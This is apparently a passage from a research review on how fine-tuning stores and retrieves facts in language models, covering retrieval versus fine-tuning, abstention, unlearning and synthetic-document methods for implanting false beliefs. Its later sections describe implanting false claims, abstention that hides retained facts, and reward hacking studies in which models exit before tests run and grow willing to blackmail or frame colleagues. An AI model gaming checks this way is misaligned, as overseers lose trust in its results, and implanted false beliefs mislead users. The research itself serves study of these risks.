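Dai and colleagues also explain why more training may not solve the problem. Once a model answers the direct questions correctly, its loss is close to zero, and there is little error left to drive further changes. They therefore added a second term:

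loss = (loss on direct questions) + λ × ‖h_mid − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

Here h_mid and h_late are the lists of numbers that represent the entity's name in a middle layer and a late one, and λ sets how much the added term counts. The term pulls h_mid towards h_late, where more of the fact seems to be available. With λ = 1, accuracy on chained questions nearly doubled in two Qwen models and rose by about a fifth in two Llama models, with no loss of direct recall. The models still failed most of these questions because their accuracy had started so low.

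Written reasoning also helped less in Dai and colleagues' experiment than in Balesni and colleagues', raising the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 12% to 39%. One likely reason is that Balesni and colleagues included worked examples of the reasoning in their training data, while Dai and colleagues only prompted for it.

Some problems give no hint that a learned fact is relevant. In one of Zhao and colleagues' reasoning tests, a user asks how many Australian parliamentarians a High Commissioner could realistically meet in four years. The relevant fact is that Brenton Browder, an invented High Commissioner, met 107. The question never names Browder, so even a model that writes out its reasoning has to recall the fact without a cue. All models scored low on the reasoning tests, including those that could recall the same facts when asked directly.

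### When to put the document in the prompt

Instead of training a model on a document, a developer can put the document in the prompt, often after a search program has picked it out of a larger collection. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, an earlier paper led by Ovadia, found that RAG consistently beat fine-tuning for teaching facts. But that comparison covered only training on unlabelled text, with no question-answer data, as *Where Should a Document Live* (Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues, 2026) points out.

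Rakotonirina and colleagues gave fine-tuning a better chance. They generated questions about each document and trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the answers it gave with the document in front of it. The five test sets included fictional patient records, company earnings reports and technical support notes. Average scores were:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No document and no training | 24.9 |
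| Fine-tuning all the weights | 59.8 |
| LoRA | 64.5 |
| Document in the prompt | 73.6 |

LoRA nearly matched the prompt on technical support (74.3 against 74.7) but scored far lower on earnings reports (49.0 against 66.8), where the model had to find figures and calculate with them. This fits Zhao and colleagues' results on numbers and reasoning.

The comparison still gave LoRA an advantage, because each document had its own add-on and the researchers loaded the right one for each question. In practice, a search may return several possibly relevant documents. When Rakotonirina and colleagues averaged the add-ons for the top search results, the technical support score fell from 57.4 with one result to 23.5 with three. A single add-on trained on all the documents scored 40.0, still well below the score with the right document in the prompt.

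In one recent comparison, fine-tuning outperformed RAG, but only when the models were trained on questions with their answers. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, tested three older open models on four-option questions about events in 2024. Training on the raw articles raised accuracy only slightly, from 28–33% to 32–39%. RAG reached 65–75%, and training on questions with their answers reached 81–88%.

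This is weak evidence that fine-tuning teaches facts better. One language model wrote the training questions and another wrote the test questions, but both worked from the same short passages, so many questions probably overlapped. The fine-tuned models also had a special output that only chose among the four options, and they may have learned to recognize what a correct option looks like. None of this would help a chat model that has to produce an answer such as "hurdy-gurdy" without seeing any options.

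For most factual questions, putting a document in the prompt works better than fine-tuning on it, if the system can reliably find the right document. The advantage is greatest when the answer depends on exact figures or on combining several facts. A document is also easier to inspect and correct than the model's weights. The main drawback is the longer prompt. Rakotonirina and colleagues' documents added roughly 1,000 to 11,000 tokens to every question. Fine-tuning makes more sense when many users ask about the same long documents, or when search often misses the relevant one.

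A developer can also fine-tune a model on documents and supply them in the prompt. After Knowledge-Instruct training, Llama's score on MultiHop-RAG with the right articles in the prompt rose from 70.7% to 80.0%, so the training helped even when the model could read the answer. Supplying Venstrand's biography only in the prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so in a later chat without the biography, the model gets no help from it but is also no more likely to guess about other musicians.

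## Why can a chat model deny knowing a fact it was trained on?

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chat model on Orla Venstrand's biography, and the model still replies that it has no information about her. There are four plausible explanations. The model may not have stored the facts. It may have stored them in a form that a chat question can't retrieve. It may retrieve the right answer but score "I don't know" higher. Or instruction tuning may have removed an answer that the base model could give.

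### Did training store the fact?

A single one-page biography may well not be enough to teach a model the facts in it, because models are slow to learn facts they have no earlier trace of. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi suggest that fine-tuning only has to strengthen the link between a term and its catalogue number if the model already has a weak one, but otherwise has to create the link.

A model can memorize a text without learning its facts, so a developer should test whether it learned the instrument by wording the prompt several ways. If no wording makes "hurdy-gurdy" more likely than before fine-tuning, the model's "I have no information about her" is probably accurate, and abstaining is justified even though the biography was in the training data.

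### A fact that the question doesn't reach

A model that fails to answer a question about a new fact may have learned the fact badly, or may not have learned how to retrieve it from that kind of question. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't separate these two causes, because the model learns the fact and its wording together. Jang and colleagues at KAIST designed an experiment to separate them. They invented pairs of countries and capitals, and mainly used Pythia-410M, a base model with 410 million parameters.

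1. Two copies of the model train on the same 1,000 capitals. One copy sees them only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." The other also sees them as a label ("Capital of A: B"), a question with its answer, a short dialogue and an instruction ("Name the capital of A: B").
2. Both copies then train on 1,000 new capitals, about 11 times each. The text is identical for both and contains only statements.
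3. The researchers test 300 of the new capitals in eight request forms. Apart from the statement, neither copy has trained on any of these forms.

The table shows how often each copy produced the right capital, averaged over eight pairs of training runs:

| Request form | Copy trained on statements only | Copy first trained on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is (the training statement) | 99.5% | 99.7% |
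| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |

Both copies had identical training on the new capitals, so the differences between them must come from what they learned beforehand. The statements-only copy had learned the facts as well as the other copy by every measure the researchers tried. For example, both copies gave the right capital almost the same probability after the training statement.

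The earlier training also helped when it covered a different subject or contained false facts. When it used facts about currencies instead, accuracy on the new capitals averaged 94.4% across two forms that end in a colon, "- Capital of X:" and "The capital of X:". When it used capitals paired with the wrong countries, accuracy averaged 68.1%. After training on statements only, it was 1.2%. The model had evidently learned a way of responding to a request that it could apply to facts it learned later.

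In another version, the researchers wrote 5% of the new capitals in the five forms and tested the model on other capitals that it had seen only as statements. Accuracy on "- Capital of X:" rose from 0% to 38.1%. When they used paraphrased statements for that 5% instead, accuracy reached only 0.3%. Rewording a fact can help a model learn it, but here the model also needed practice with requests.

The ending of the request mattered most. Changing "- Capital of X:" to "- Capital of X is" raised the statements-only copy's score from 0% to 94.8%, while putting 30 tokens of unrelated text before a request changed little. Jang and colleagues therefore looked at the model's internal activity at the last token before the answer, which they call the context state.

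The statements-only copy had 0% accuracy on the request "- Capital of X:". Replacing its context state in an early layer with the one the same copy produced after "The capital of X is" raised accuracy to 96.3%. The reverse swap cut accuracy on "The capital of X is" from 99.7% to 2.3%. Changing this state was therefore enough to switch retrieval on or off.

A state taken from a request about a different country worked almost as well (95.1%), and so did one from a request about a currency (94.6%), so the replacement state doesn't simply contain the answer. A random state of the same size did not restore any accuracy, nor did replacing the activity at the country's name. Much of the effect came from a single direction, which raised accuracy to 92.1% when the researchers added it to the context state.

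The context state also matters during training. In a final experiment, the researchers trained the model on the new capitals while shifting its context state towards the states of other request forms, without changing the text. They then tested the model without the shift. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after training with no shift and 10.0% after training with a random one.

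This is strong evidence that a model can store a fact and still fail to retrieve it, but weaker evidence about chat models. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, none was a chat assistant, and the tests did not include chat questions or measure abstention. A chat model has been trained on a huge number of questions, so it may be more like the copy trained on five forms. Even among the small models, a Qwen model trained only on statements got 60.3% on "- Capital of X:", presumably because its pretraining included similar requests.

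However, practice didn't help with every form. The five-form copy still mostly failed on "X's capital is" and "X capital:", whose wording overlapped least with its training. A chat question ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which never appears in a biography. It is an open question whether this difference can also keep a model from recalling a fact.

### Retrieval failures in commercial models

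Larger chat models also fail to recall facts they have stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model usually supplied it after reading the passage that led up to it, typically about 100 words. They counted it as known if the model usually answered four questions about it correctly, two in each direction (for example, where a band first played, and which band first played there).

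GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading models of 2025, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third without written reasoning. The problem was worse for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages but could directly recall only 63.3% of those. For the most-visited pages, the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%. A long passage may reveal more about the answer than a question does, so the models may have guessed some of the "encoded" facts, though the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

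Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in 104 statistical tests, which seems to contradict the KAIST results. But they compared ordinary questions with each other, in models with plenty of training in answering them. Jang and colleagues compared forms as different as a sentence and a list entry, in models with little training on some of them. Together, the results suggest that rephrasing a chat question is less likely to help than changing the kind of request.

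Few of the failures in the Wikipedia test could have been abstentions. The prompt asked only for an answer, and fewer than 5% of the replies were partly correct, unattempted or impossible to verify. When retrieval failed, these models usually gave a wrong answer. A failed retrieval therefore leads to "I don't know" only if the model has also learned to abstain when it has no better answer.

### When "I don't know" outscores the right answer

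A model might retrieve "hurdy-gurdy" in response to a chat question and still abstain. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers for the first token of the reply when a user asks which instrument Venstrand plays. For simplicity, it assumes that only four tokens are possible, of which "Sorry" begins an abstention.

| First token | Logit before fine-tuning | Probability | Logit after fine-tuning | Probability |
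|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 9.0 | 97.1% | 9.0 | 71.6% |
| Hurdy | 1.0 | 0.03% | 8.0 | 26.3% |
| Violin | 5.0 | 1.8% | 5.0 | 1.3% |
| Piano | 4.5 | 1.1% | 4.5 | 0.8% |

In this example, fine-tuning has moved "Hurdy" from the least likely instrument to the most likely, about 20 times as likely as "Violin". But it still scores one point below "Sorry", so the commit-abstain margin, the measure that Nguyen and colleagues use, is 8 − 9 = −1. A model that always picks the most likely token will abstain every time. If the developer rules out "Sorry", the model outputs "hurdy-gurdy" with 93% probability.

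Lowering the logit of "Sorry" by two points would make the model give the right answer. The model would still abstain about another invented musician who has no biography, because her logits would be those in the "before" column. Lowering the logit of "Sorry" by five points would make the model say that she plays the violin.

A general drop in the score of "I don't know" therefore can't by itself explain why a model guesses about unfamiliar people but still abstains on Venstrand. Perhaps the model doesn't retrieve the hurdy-gurdy fact when asked in chat, or perhaps it scores "I don't know" higher for Venstrand than for unfamiliar people.

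Training can teach a model to withhold answers it could otherwise give, as Kang and colleagues did with random "I don't know" labels. But their experiment used facts from pretraining and directly trained the model to abstain when it shouldn't. Fine-tuning a model on a biography instead teaches it a new fact and leaves its existing habit of abstaining alone.

Itai and colleagues made Qwen3-4B abstain less often on fictional entities by subtracting their fictional-entity direction in the middle layers. But the grader recorded only whether the model abstained, and the model had no correct answers to give because it had never been taught about these entities. Repeating the experiment on a model that had learned about them would be a good test of whether abstention hides correct answers.

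### Does fine-tuning make an invented name familiar?

Venstrand's name might still not activate the model's known-entity features after fine-tuning. The model would then still decline by default, which would keep the score for "I don't know" high.

The signal seems to depend on what a model was trained on. Ferrando and colleagues tested 283 titles of songs released after their models' knowledge cutoff. As expected, the unknown-entity features were active more often on these titles, and the known-entity features less often. It is reasonable to expect that enough training on a new name would also change the signal, but Ferrando and colleagues compared names that pretraining had or hadn't covered, and didn't add names by fine-tuning.

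The closest experiment is *Fresh in memory* (2025), which fine-tuned a model with about a billion parameters on several groups of entities, one group after another. Simple classifiers could distinguish entities learned earlier from those learned later using the model's internal activity, even for entities that the classifiers hadn't trained on. Fine-tuning evidently changes how the model represents the entities it covers in a way that is shared across them. But a difference that reflects when the model learned about an entity doesn't necessarily reflect familiarity, and it may not affect abstention.

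No published experiment seems to have fine-tuned a chat model on a fictional entity and then checked whether its known-entity features became active. The claim that the model abstains because these features stay inactive is an inference from how they behave on other names.

### Did instruction tuning remove the answer?

Instruction tuning can remove only what a model has already learned. If a developer fine-tunes a finished chat model on Venstrand's biography, the model learns her facts after instruction tuning, so that tuning can't have removed them. Such a loss can explain a denial only when a base model learns the facts before it becomes a chat model. One of Ovadia and colleagues' models answered questions about invented companies worse after instruction tuning than before, so this loss does occur with new facts.

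Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, measured a similar loss for real facts. They asked base models and their instruction-tuned versions for the areas of 100 lakes and other places, and accepted any number within 5% of the right one. They sampled each model 8 to 12 times per question and took the most common answer. For each model, the table gives the score with its best wording:

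| Model | Base model, sentence to complete | Tuned model, chat | Tuned model, sentence to complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Khalil and Mourad call the loss an "instruction tax". The chat format alone can't explain it, because the tuned Gemma 3 27B did no better when given a sentence to complete. When sampled repeatedly, the base model gave the right answer at least once for 95% of the places, but the tuned model in chat did so for only 69%. Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned model had forgotten some of the facts.

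Instruction tuning may have made some answers unlikely without deleting them, and the scores can't rule this out. If a model gives the right answer 5% of the time, 12 samples will all miss it more than half the time (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54). Khalil and Mourad also don't report how many of the misses were abstentions. A reply of "I don't know" contains no number, so abstaining could account for part of the drop in scores.

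The loss is not always large. Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Nemo lost only 0.08 in chat. When Khalil and Mourad ran their complete question-answering system on six kinds of facts and changed only the weights, the tuned versions of both Gemma 3 models scored 0.085 lower than the base versions, while Mistral Nemo lost 0.016 and Gemma 2 lost nothing. The size of the loss seems to depend on how the developer tunes the model and which facts it has to recall.

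### Facts that survive a failed answer

Other experiments show why a missing answer is weak evidence that the model has lost the fact. *Inside-Out* pairs right answers with wrong ones and defines knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. The scores can come from the probabilities the model gives to possible answers or from a classifier that uses the model's internal activity. On about 1,700 questions, the classifier revealed more knowledge than any of the other scores for all three chat models tested. The difference averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model.

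When asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. It never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples, but the classifier ranked that answer first. Across all the models, on 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though none of the 1,000 samples was right.

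This shows that the models recognized answers they could hardly ever produce, but recognition is easier than recall. The question about the bus contains "Volvo", a strong hint once "Volvo Buses" is on the list. With an invented biography, a researcher could remove such hints by comparing the true answer with others that fit the question equally well, such as other unusual instruments.

Fine-tuning on one subject can also make a model appear to forget others. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 base model on multiple-choice medical questions. Its score on TriviaQA, where a reply had to match an accepted answer exactly, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. Its accuracy barely changed when they asked the same questions in multiple-choice form.

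They then examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before the medical training but not after it. In 77.3% of these cases, the reply was too long or in the wrong format. The rest included wrong answers, acceptable answers that the strict matching had rejected, and replies that gave no answer. Putting four worked examples in the prompt recovered 90% of the 300, so the model had lost far less than the drop in its score suggested.

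Chen and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by adding a penalty during the medical training. They also ran the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, and the penalty grew as its next-token predictions moved away from those of the original model. This raised the TriviaQA score from 44.0% to 51.6%, recovering a little over a third of the loss. Training on the same Wikipedia text without the penalty lowered the score to 32.9%, so the improvement came from keeping the original predictions and not from the additional text.

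Changing a single internal feature can also restore some of the lost answers. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) fine-tuned three base models on facts the models didn't know, which made them worse at answering other questions. Steering one feature at a time restored part of the lost accuracy. A copy fine-tuned only on familiar facts could give 72% to 87% of the recovered answers. Training on unfamiliar facts had blocked access to those answers without erasing them. None of the models had learned to abstain, so they failed by giving wrong answers.

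Writing out its reasoning can also help a model recall some of these facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested models with reasoning switched on and off, sampling up to 100 answers to each question. With reasoning on, the right answer appeared for more questions, nearly twice as many in some cases. Most of the questions asked for a single fact, so they needed little step-by-step reasoning.

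Part of the benefit of reasoning came simply from having more tokens to process. When the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash was replaced with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one test rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The content of the reasoning also helped, because recalling related facts made the right answer easier to retrieve. But if the model made up any of those facts, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

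In the Wikipedia test, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. A developer whose model denies knowing about Venstrand should therefore ask again with reasoning on before concluding that the model hasn't encoded the fact about the hurdy-gurdy.

### Hiding a fact without erasing it

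Abstention can also hide a fact on purpose. Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model forget something, such as private information about a person. One simple method is to fine-tune the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about it. Training then minimizes

−log P("I don't know" | question).

This loss falls as abstention becomes more likely, whether or not the model retains the fact. In the invented example, raising the logit of "Sorry" from 9 to 15 would make the model abstain almost every time it is asked about Venstrand, even if the logit of "Hurdy" stayed at 8. The model would appear to have forgotten her instrument, but it might still complete the sentence "Orla Venstrand plays the" correctly.

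In Lim and colleagues' experiment, steering made chat models decline about nine in ten trivia questions that they had previously answered. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so every fact stored in them was still there, which shows that abstention can conceal facts on a large scale. Fine-tuning could have much the same effect, but it changes the weights and might damage the facts as well. The experiment therefore doesn't show that every model trained to say "I don't know" still has the facts it withholds.

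To tell whether a model has lost a fact or just doesn't give it when asked, a tester has to do more than ask questions. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) uses small models trained on synthetic biographies and scores them separately on completing a biography and answering questions about it. If a model declines the question but completes the biography correctly, the fact is still stored in the model. If it fails at both, the fact may be lost, or the tester may not have found a prompt that retrieves it.

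### Tests that tell the explanations apart

A developer can distinguish the four explanations by running tests in a suitable order. The tests need many invented people, because a model may guess one person's instrument by luck. As controls, they also need a copy of the model from before fine-tuning and a group of invented people without biographies.

1. **Read the replies.** Separate abstentions from wrong answers, safety refusals and right answers in an unexpected format. Then add a few worked examples about other people to the prompt. If the right answers now appear, the facts are available and the original prompt was at fault.

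2. **Complete a sentence.** Outside the chat format, give the model the start of a training sentence and several rewordings of it. If the right answer is no more likely than it was before fine-tuning, training probably didn't store the fact. If it appears only after the exact training sentence, the model has memorized the text but may not be able to use the fact elsewhere.

3. **Rank the answers in chat.** Ask the normal chat question, but compare only the probabilities of possible instruments and ignore "I don't know". If "hurdy-gurdy" comes first, and didn't before fine-tuning, the question reaches the fact and the abstention is outscoring it. If the model passed the sentence test but fails this one, the chat question isn't reaching the fact.

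4. **Require an answer.** Tell the model to name an instrument even if it is unsure. If abstention was hiding the facts, it should now be right about most of the people with biographies, and no better than before fine-tuning about the others.

5. **Change the request.** If the model failed the ranking test, turn on reasoning, or start its reply with "Orla Venstrand plays the" and let it continue. A right answer confirms that the fact was there but the original question didn't retrieve it. Starting the reply also prevents an abstention, so without the ranking test, this result could mean either that retrieval had failed or that "I don't know" had outscored the answer.

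6. **Change the internal activity.** With access to the weights, replace the context state with one from a successful request, as Jang and colleagues did. Separately, subtract an abstention direction. In both cases, count right answers and not just the drop in abstentions, because a model that stops abstaining may only have started guessing.

7. **Compare with the base model.** This applies only if the model learned the facts before instruction tuning. Give the base and tuned models the same sentences to complete. If only the base model succeeds, instruction tuning has made the facts harder to retrieve or removed them. Then retrain the tuned model briefly on these facts and on some entirely new ones. If it learns the old facts faster, some trace of them probably survived.

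The ranking test can be used even on a model that follows instructions poorly. In *AutoDataBench*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) used a version of it on Talkie, a chat model pretrained only on text from before 1931. After teaching it later facts, they calculated the average log-probability per token of each possible answer and picked the answer with the highest average. Without averaging, a long answer such as "hurdy-gurdy" would be at a disadvantage against a short one such as "violin".

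The developer should record the results separately for each fact. The same model may rank the correct answer first for Venstrand's instrument but still abstain, fail to retrieve her birthplace when asked in chat, and never have learned the year of her first concert. More training on the biography might help with the year but leave the other two abstentions unchanged.

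## Do models treat implanted facts as true?

A fine-tuned model that says Orla Venstrand plays the hurdy-gurdy may have learned only which words follow a question about her instrument. A model that treated the fact as true would also use it in other tasks, such as planning her tour equipment, and wouldn't drop it as soon as a user called her a violinist. Researchers say a model believes a claim when it behaves this way. They mostly study false claims, because a model that has already learned the truth has to choose between it and the false claim.

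### How synthetic document fine-tuning works

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used synthetic document fine-tuning to implant false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, an open chat model. One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The method has five steps:

1. Describe a world in which the claim is true, in several paragraphs that include background, supporting reasons and consequences.
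2. Have a language model list kinds of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then think of ideas for each kind, write the documents and revise them.
3. Put the same short tag at the start of every document, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. This makes the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
4. Train the chat model to predict the next token of these texts, as in pretraining. Leave the tag itself out of the loss.
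5. Test the model in ordinary chats, without the tag.

Slocum and colleagues typically used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens per claim. Generating them cost about $80 with one model and $16 with another. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, but very implausible claims benefited from more.

With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, using more distinct prompts to make them more varied had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions about the claim, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in related reasoning. How realistic the documents were mattered much less than whether they stated the claim clearly and consistently, and citing famous institutions instead of invented ones made no difference.

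Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false, but this weakened belief only in the most implausible claims. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in every model tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5. Models also learned claims labelled as fictional as if they were true, so marking Venstrand's biography as fiction probably wouldn't stop a model from treating her as a real musician.

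Slocum and colleagues found one way to keep a model from believing an implanted claim. They trained it on chats in which the system prompt told it to pretend that the claim was true. After they removed the prompt, the model no longer treated the claim as true.

### Three tests of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, usually one per model, and had another language model judge whether each reply fitted the false version or the true one. They tested three things:

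- **Use in related reasoning.** The model wrote code for a smart oven, answered questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimated a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. None of these tasks asks for the baking temperature, but it affects all of them.
- **Resistance to challenge.** A prompt told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. In other tests, the model had to find the error in a text containing the claim, or defend the claim over four turns against a second model.
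- **Internal representation.** A truth probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity for unrelated true and false statements, judged whether the implanted claim looked true.

They compared the method with two alternatives. One was a system prompt, the most convincing of 20 that Claude wrote for each claim. The other was AlphaEdit, which directly changes particular weights to replace one association with another, such as 350°F with 450°F.

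| Method | Use in related reasoning | Resistance to challenge | Internal representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Good | Poor | Usually looks true to a standard probe |
| Direct weight edits | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Synthetic document fine-tuning | Good | Good, except for the most implausible claims | Usually looks true to a standard probe |

The middle column is the most useful for telling belief from pretence. When Slocum and colleagues told an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true, it did well on direct questions but poorly once they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning. Direct weight edits often changed one consequence of a claim without producing a coherent set of beliefs, perhaps partly because AlphaEdit works best on short, simple facts, while these claims came with long supporting stories.

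More reasoning didn't undo the fine-tuning either. Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, rarely changed its position while reasoning for up to 1,200 tokens. In one case it acknowledged that 350°F was common advice and still chose 450°F. Slocum and colleagues point out that developers may not have trained current models to use reasoning to question their beliefs, so later models could behave differently.

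In a stricter internal test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in a smaller model. They then trained probes to separate true from false across these facts and 20 others they hadn't implanted. On topics left out of their training, the probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, missing only some events from around the model's knowledge cutoff. But a probe can succeed without the model disbelieving the claim. For example, the synthetic documents used many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text did, and the probes may have picked up traces of that.

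### Plausible claims go deeper

Slocum and colleagues sorted their claims by how much they conflicted with what the model already knew:

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of countries, in January 2025 |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
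| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

Fine-tuning worked well on the first three kinds in most tests, but the obvious falsehoods were much more fragile. A model trained on the claim about gravity used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly called the law false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. On the stricter internal test, the probes detected none of the false events after the cutoff and only two of the five before it.

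The model's probabilities before training predicted fairly well which claims it would later treat as true. The probability it gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions explained about 60% of the variation in most later belief scores. Its ratings of how plausible the claims were predicted much less.

For events after the cutoff, though, Slocum and colleagues calculated belief scores only from replies that gave an answer. When asked open-ended questions about these events, the original model declined 50% of the time because they were too recent, and fine-tuned models still declined 20% of the time. Suppose a model abstains on 20 of 100 questions and gives the implanted version in 76 of the other 80. Its belief score is 95%, but a user gets the implanted version only 76% of the time. At least some of the fine-tuned models' abstentions were probably unwarranted, since each model had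 just been trained on thousands of documents about the event.

### Claims that conflict and names that are new

To implant a false baking temperature, training has to displace the true one. The claim that Orla Venstrand plays the hurdy-gurdy conflicts with nothing in the model's pretraining data, because her name does not appear there. The main obstacle to implanting this claim is the model's tendency to respond that it has no information about her.

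Most of the evidence on belief depth concerns the first situation. Events after the cutoff are closer to the second, but they often involve familiar names, such as Indonesia. The resistance tests also pit a false version against a true one. A test for Venstrand would have to challenge the model differently, perhaps by insisting that no such musician exists. Slocum and colleagues' main tests don't include such a challenge.

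The results on plausibility suggest that a fact about Venstrand should be easier to implant than a false law of gravity. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), a study of reward hacking, provides indirect support. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is checked, for instance by making a program exit before its tests run. Models that learn to do this can become broadly misaligned, including becoming more willing to blackmail people or frame a colleague.

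Jose and Stastny trained a model on 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, hoping to break the link between hacking and other bad behaviour. The model then passed tests of belief depth similar to those used by Slocum and colleagues. But after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that hadn't trained on the documents. In a second experiment, the documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances, and this time the models adopted those stances after learning to hack.

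Synthetic documents therefore seem to add a new association more reliably than they override an old one. They can also leave an old association in place while the model passes every test of belief. However, these experiments were about attitudes to cheating, not facts about unfamiliar people.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, tested invented names more directly. They trained two chat models on documents that described unusual model behaviours and also mentioned invented companies, people and products. They measured how likely each model was to complete a sentence by calling those entities real instead of fictional. The average probability rose from 25% to 95% in Qwen3-14B and from 38% to 95% in Llama 3.3 70B. The models had come to treat the names as real, but this test doesn't show whether they could recall anything about the entities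 or would stand by it when challenged.

### Believing whatever the prompt contains

Synthetic document fine-tuning normally needs a new training run for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would believe any claim placed between special tags in its prompt. They put a false claim between the tags, followed it with a document that assumed the claim was true, and trained the model to predict only the document. They repeated this for thousands of claims, then tested the model on claims it had never seen.

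A reply counted as showing belief if it acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B's belief rate rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. The test claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which may have made them easier. On claims from two public datasets, the rate after 4,000 training claims was about 60%.

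On questions about consequences and rough estimates, the prompt-conditioned model did nearly as well as models fine-tuned separately on each claim. It held to its claims less often than they did when a question assumed the truth or a user contradicted it twice. In a test with 80 claims, it held to them in 47% of conversations, compared with under 1% for the original model given the same claims in its prompt.

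Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward replies that acted on the claim without citing the prompt, which raised the figure to 55%. Because the reward closely matched their measure of belief, they warn that the model may simply have learned not to mention the prompt.

They therefore used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words, and counted how many of the top ten were words such as "false" and "wrong". Just after the claim, the original model averaged 0.53 such words for false claims and 0.007 for true ones. The prompt-conditioned model averaged about 0.01 for both, which supports the idea that it wasn't internally rejecting the claims. But the training also made these words much rarer for false statements outside the tags, so the low count may partly reflect a model that has become worse at detecting falsehoods in its prompt.

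Unlike ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning, this method was weak on events after the cutoff. Sutradhar and Roger's explanation is that the model knew nothing about these events beforehand, so it attributed them to the prompt. A fact about Venstrand could well have the same problem.

### Can the model still tell real from invented?

Training a model to believe in one invented thing may affect how it treats others. Nutter and colleagues call this "reality drift" and measure it with entities that appear in none of the training documents. The model reads a question such as "Is orrenite real or fictional?" and the start of a reply, "It is". In Sutradhar and Roger's version of the test, the score for an entity e is

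p(e) = P("real") / [P("real") + P("fictional")],

averaged over several wordings and system prompts. Separation is the average p(e) for real entities minus the average for invented ones. A model that distinguishes them perfectly scores 1, and one that can't distinguish them scores about 0.

Sutradhar and Roger paired each of 24 invented entities with a real one of the same type. For example, they paired orrenite, an invented mineral, with olivine. They also tested well-known fictional entities, such as Hogwarts, and paired these with real counterparts.

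| Model | Separation from invented entities | Separation from famous fiction | Average p(e) for invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.938 | 0.992 | 0.008 |
| Fine-tuned on one claim (average of 25 models) | 0.620 | 0.925 | 0.343 |
| Prompt-conditioned | 0.842 | 0.985 | 0.116 |

Fine-tuning on a single claim made the models far more confident that unrelated invented things were real, while they remained just as confident about real things. The prompt-conditioned model better preserved the distinction between real and invented things. It is unclear how much of this came from conditioning on the prompt, because the training data also included ordinary instructions with the original model's own answers, which helped preserve its normal behaviour.

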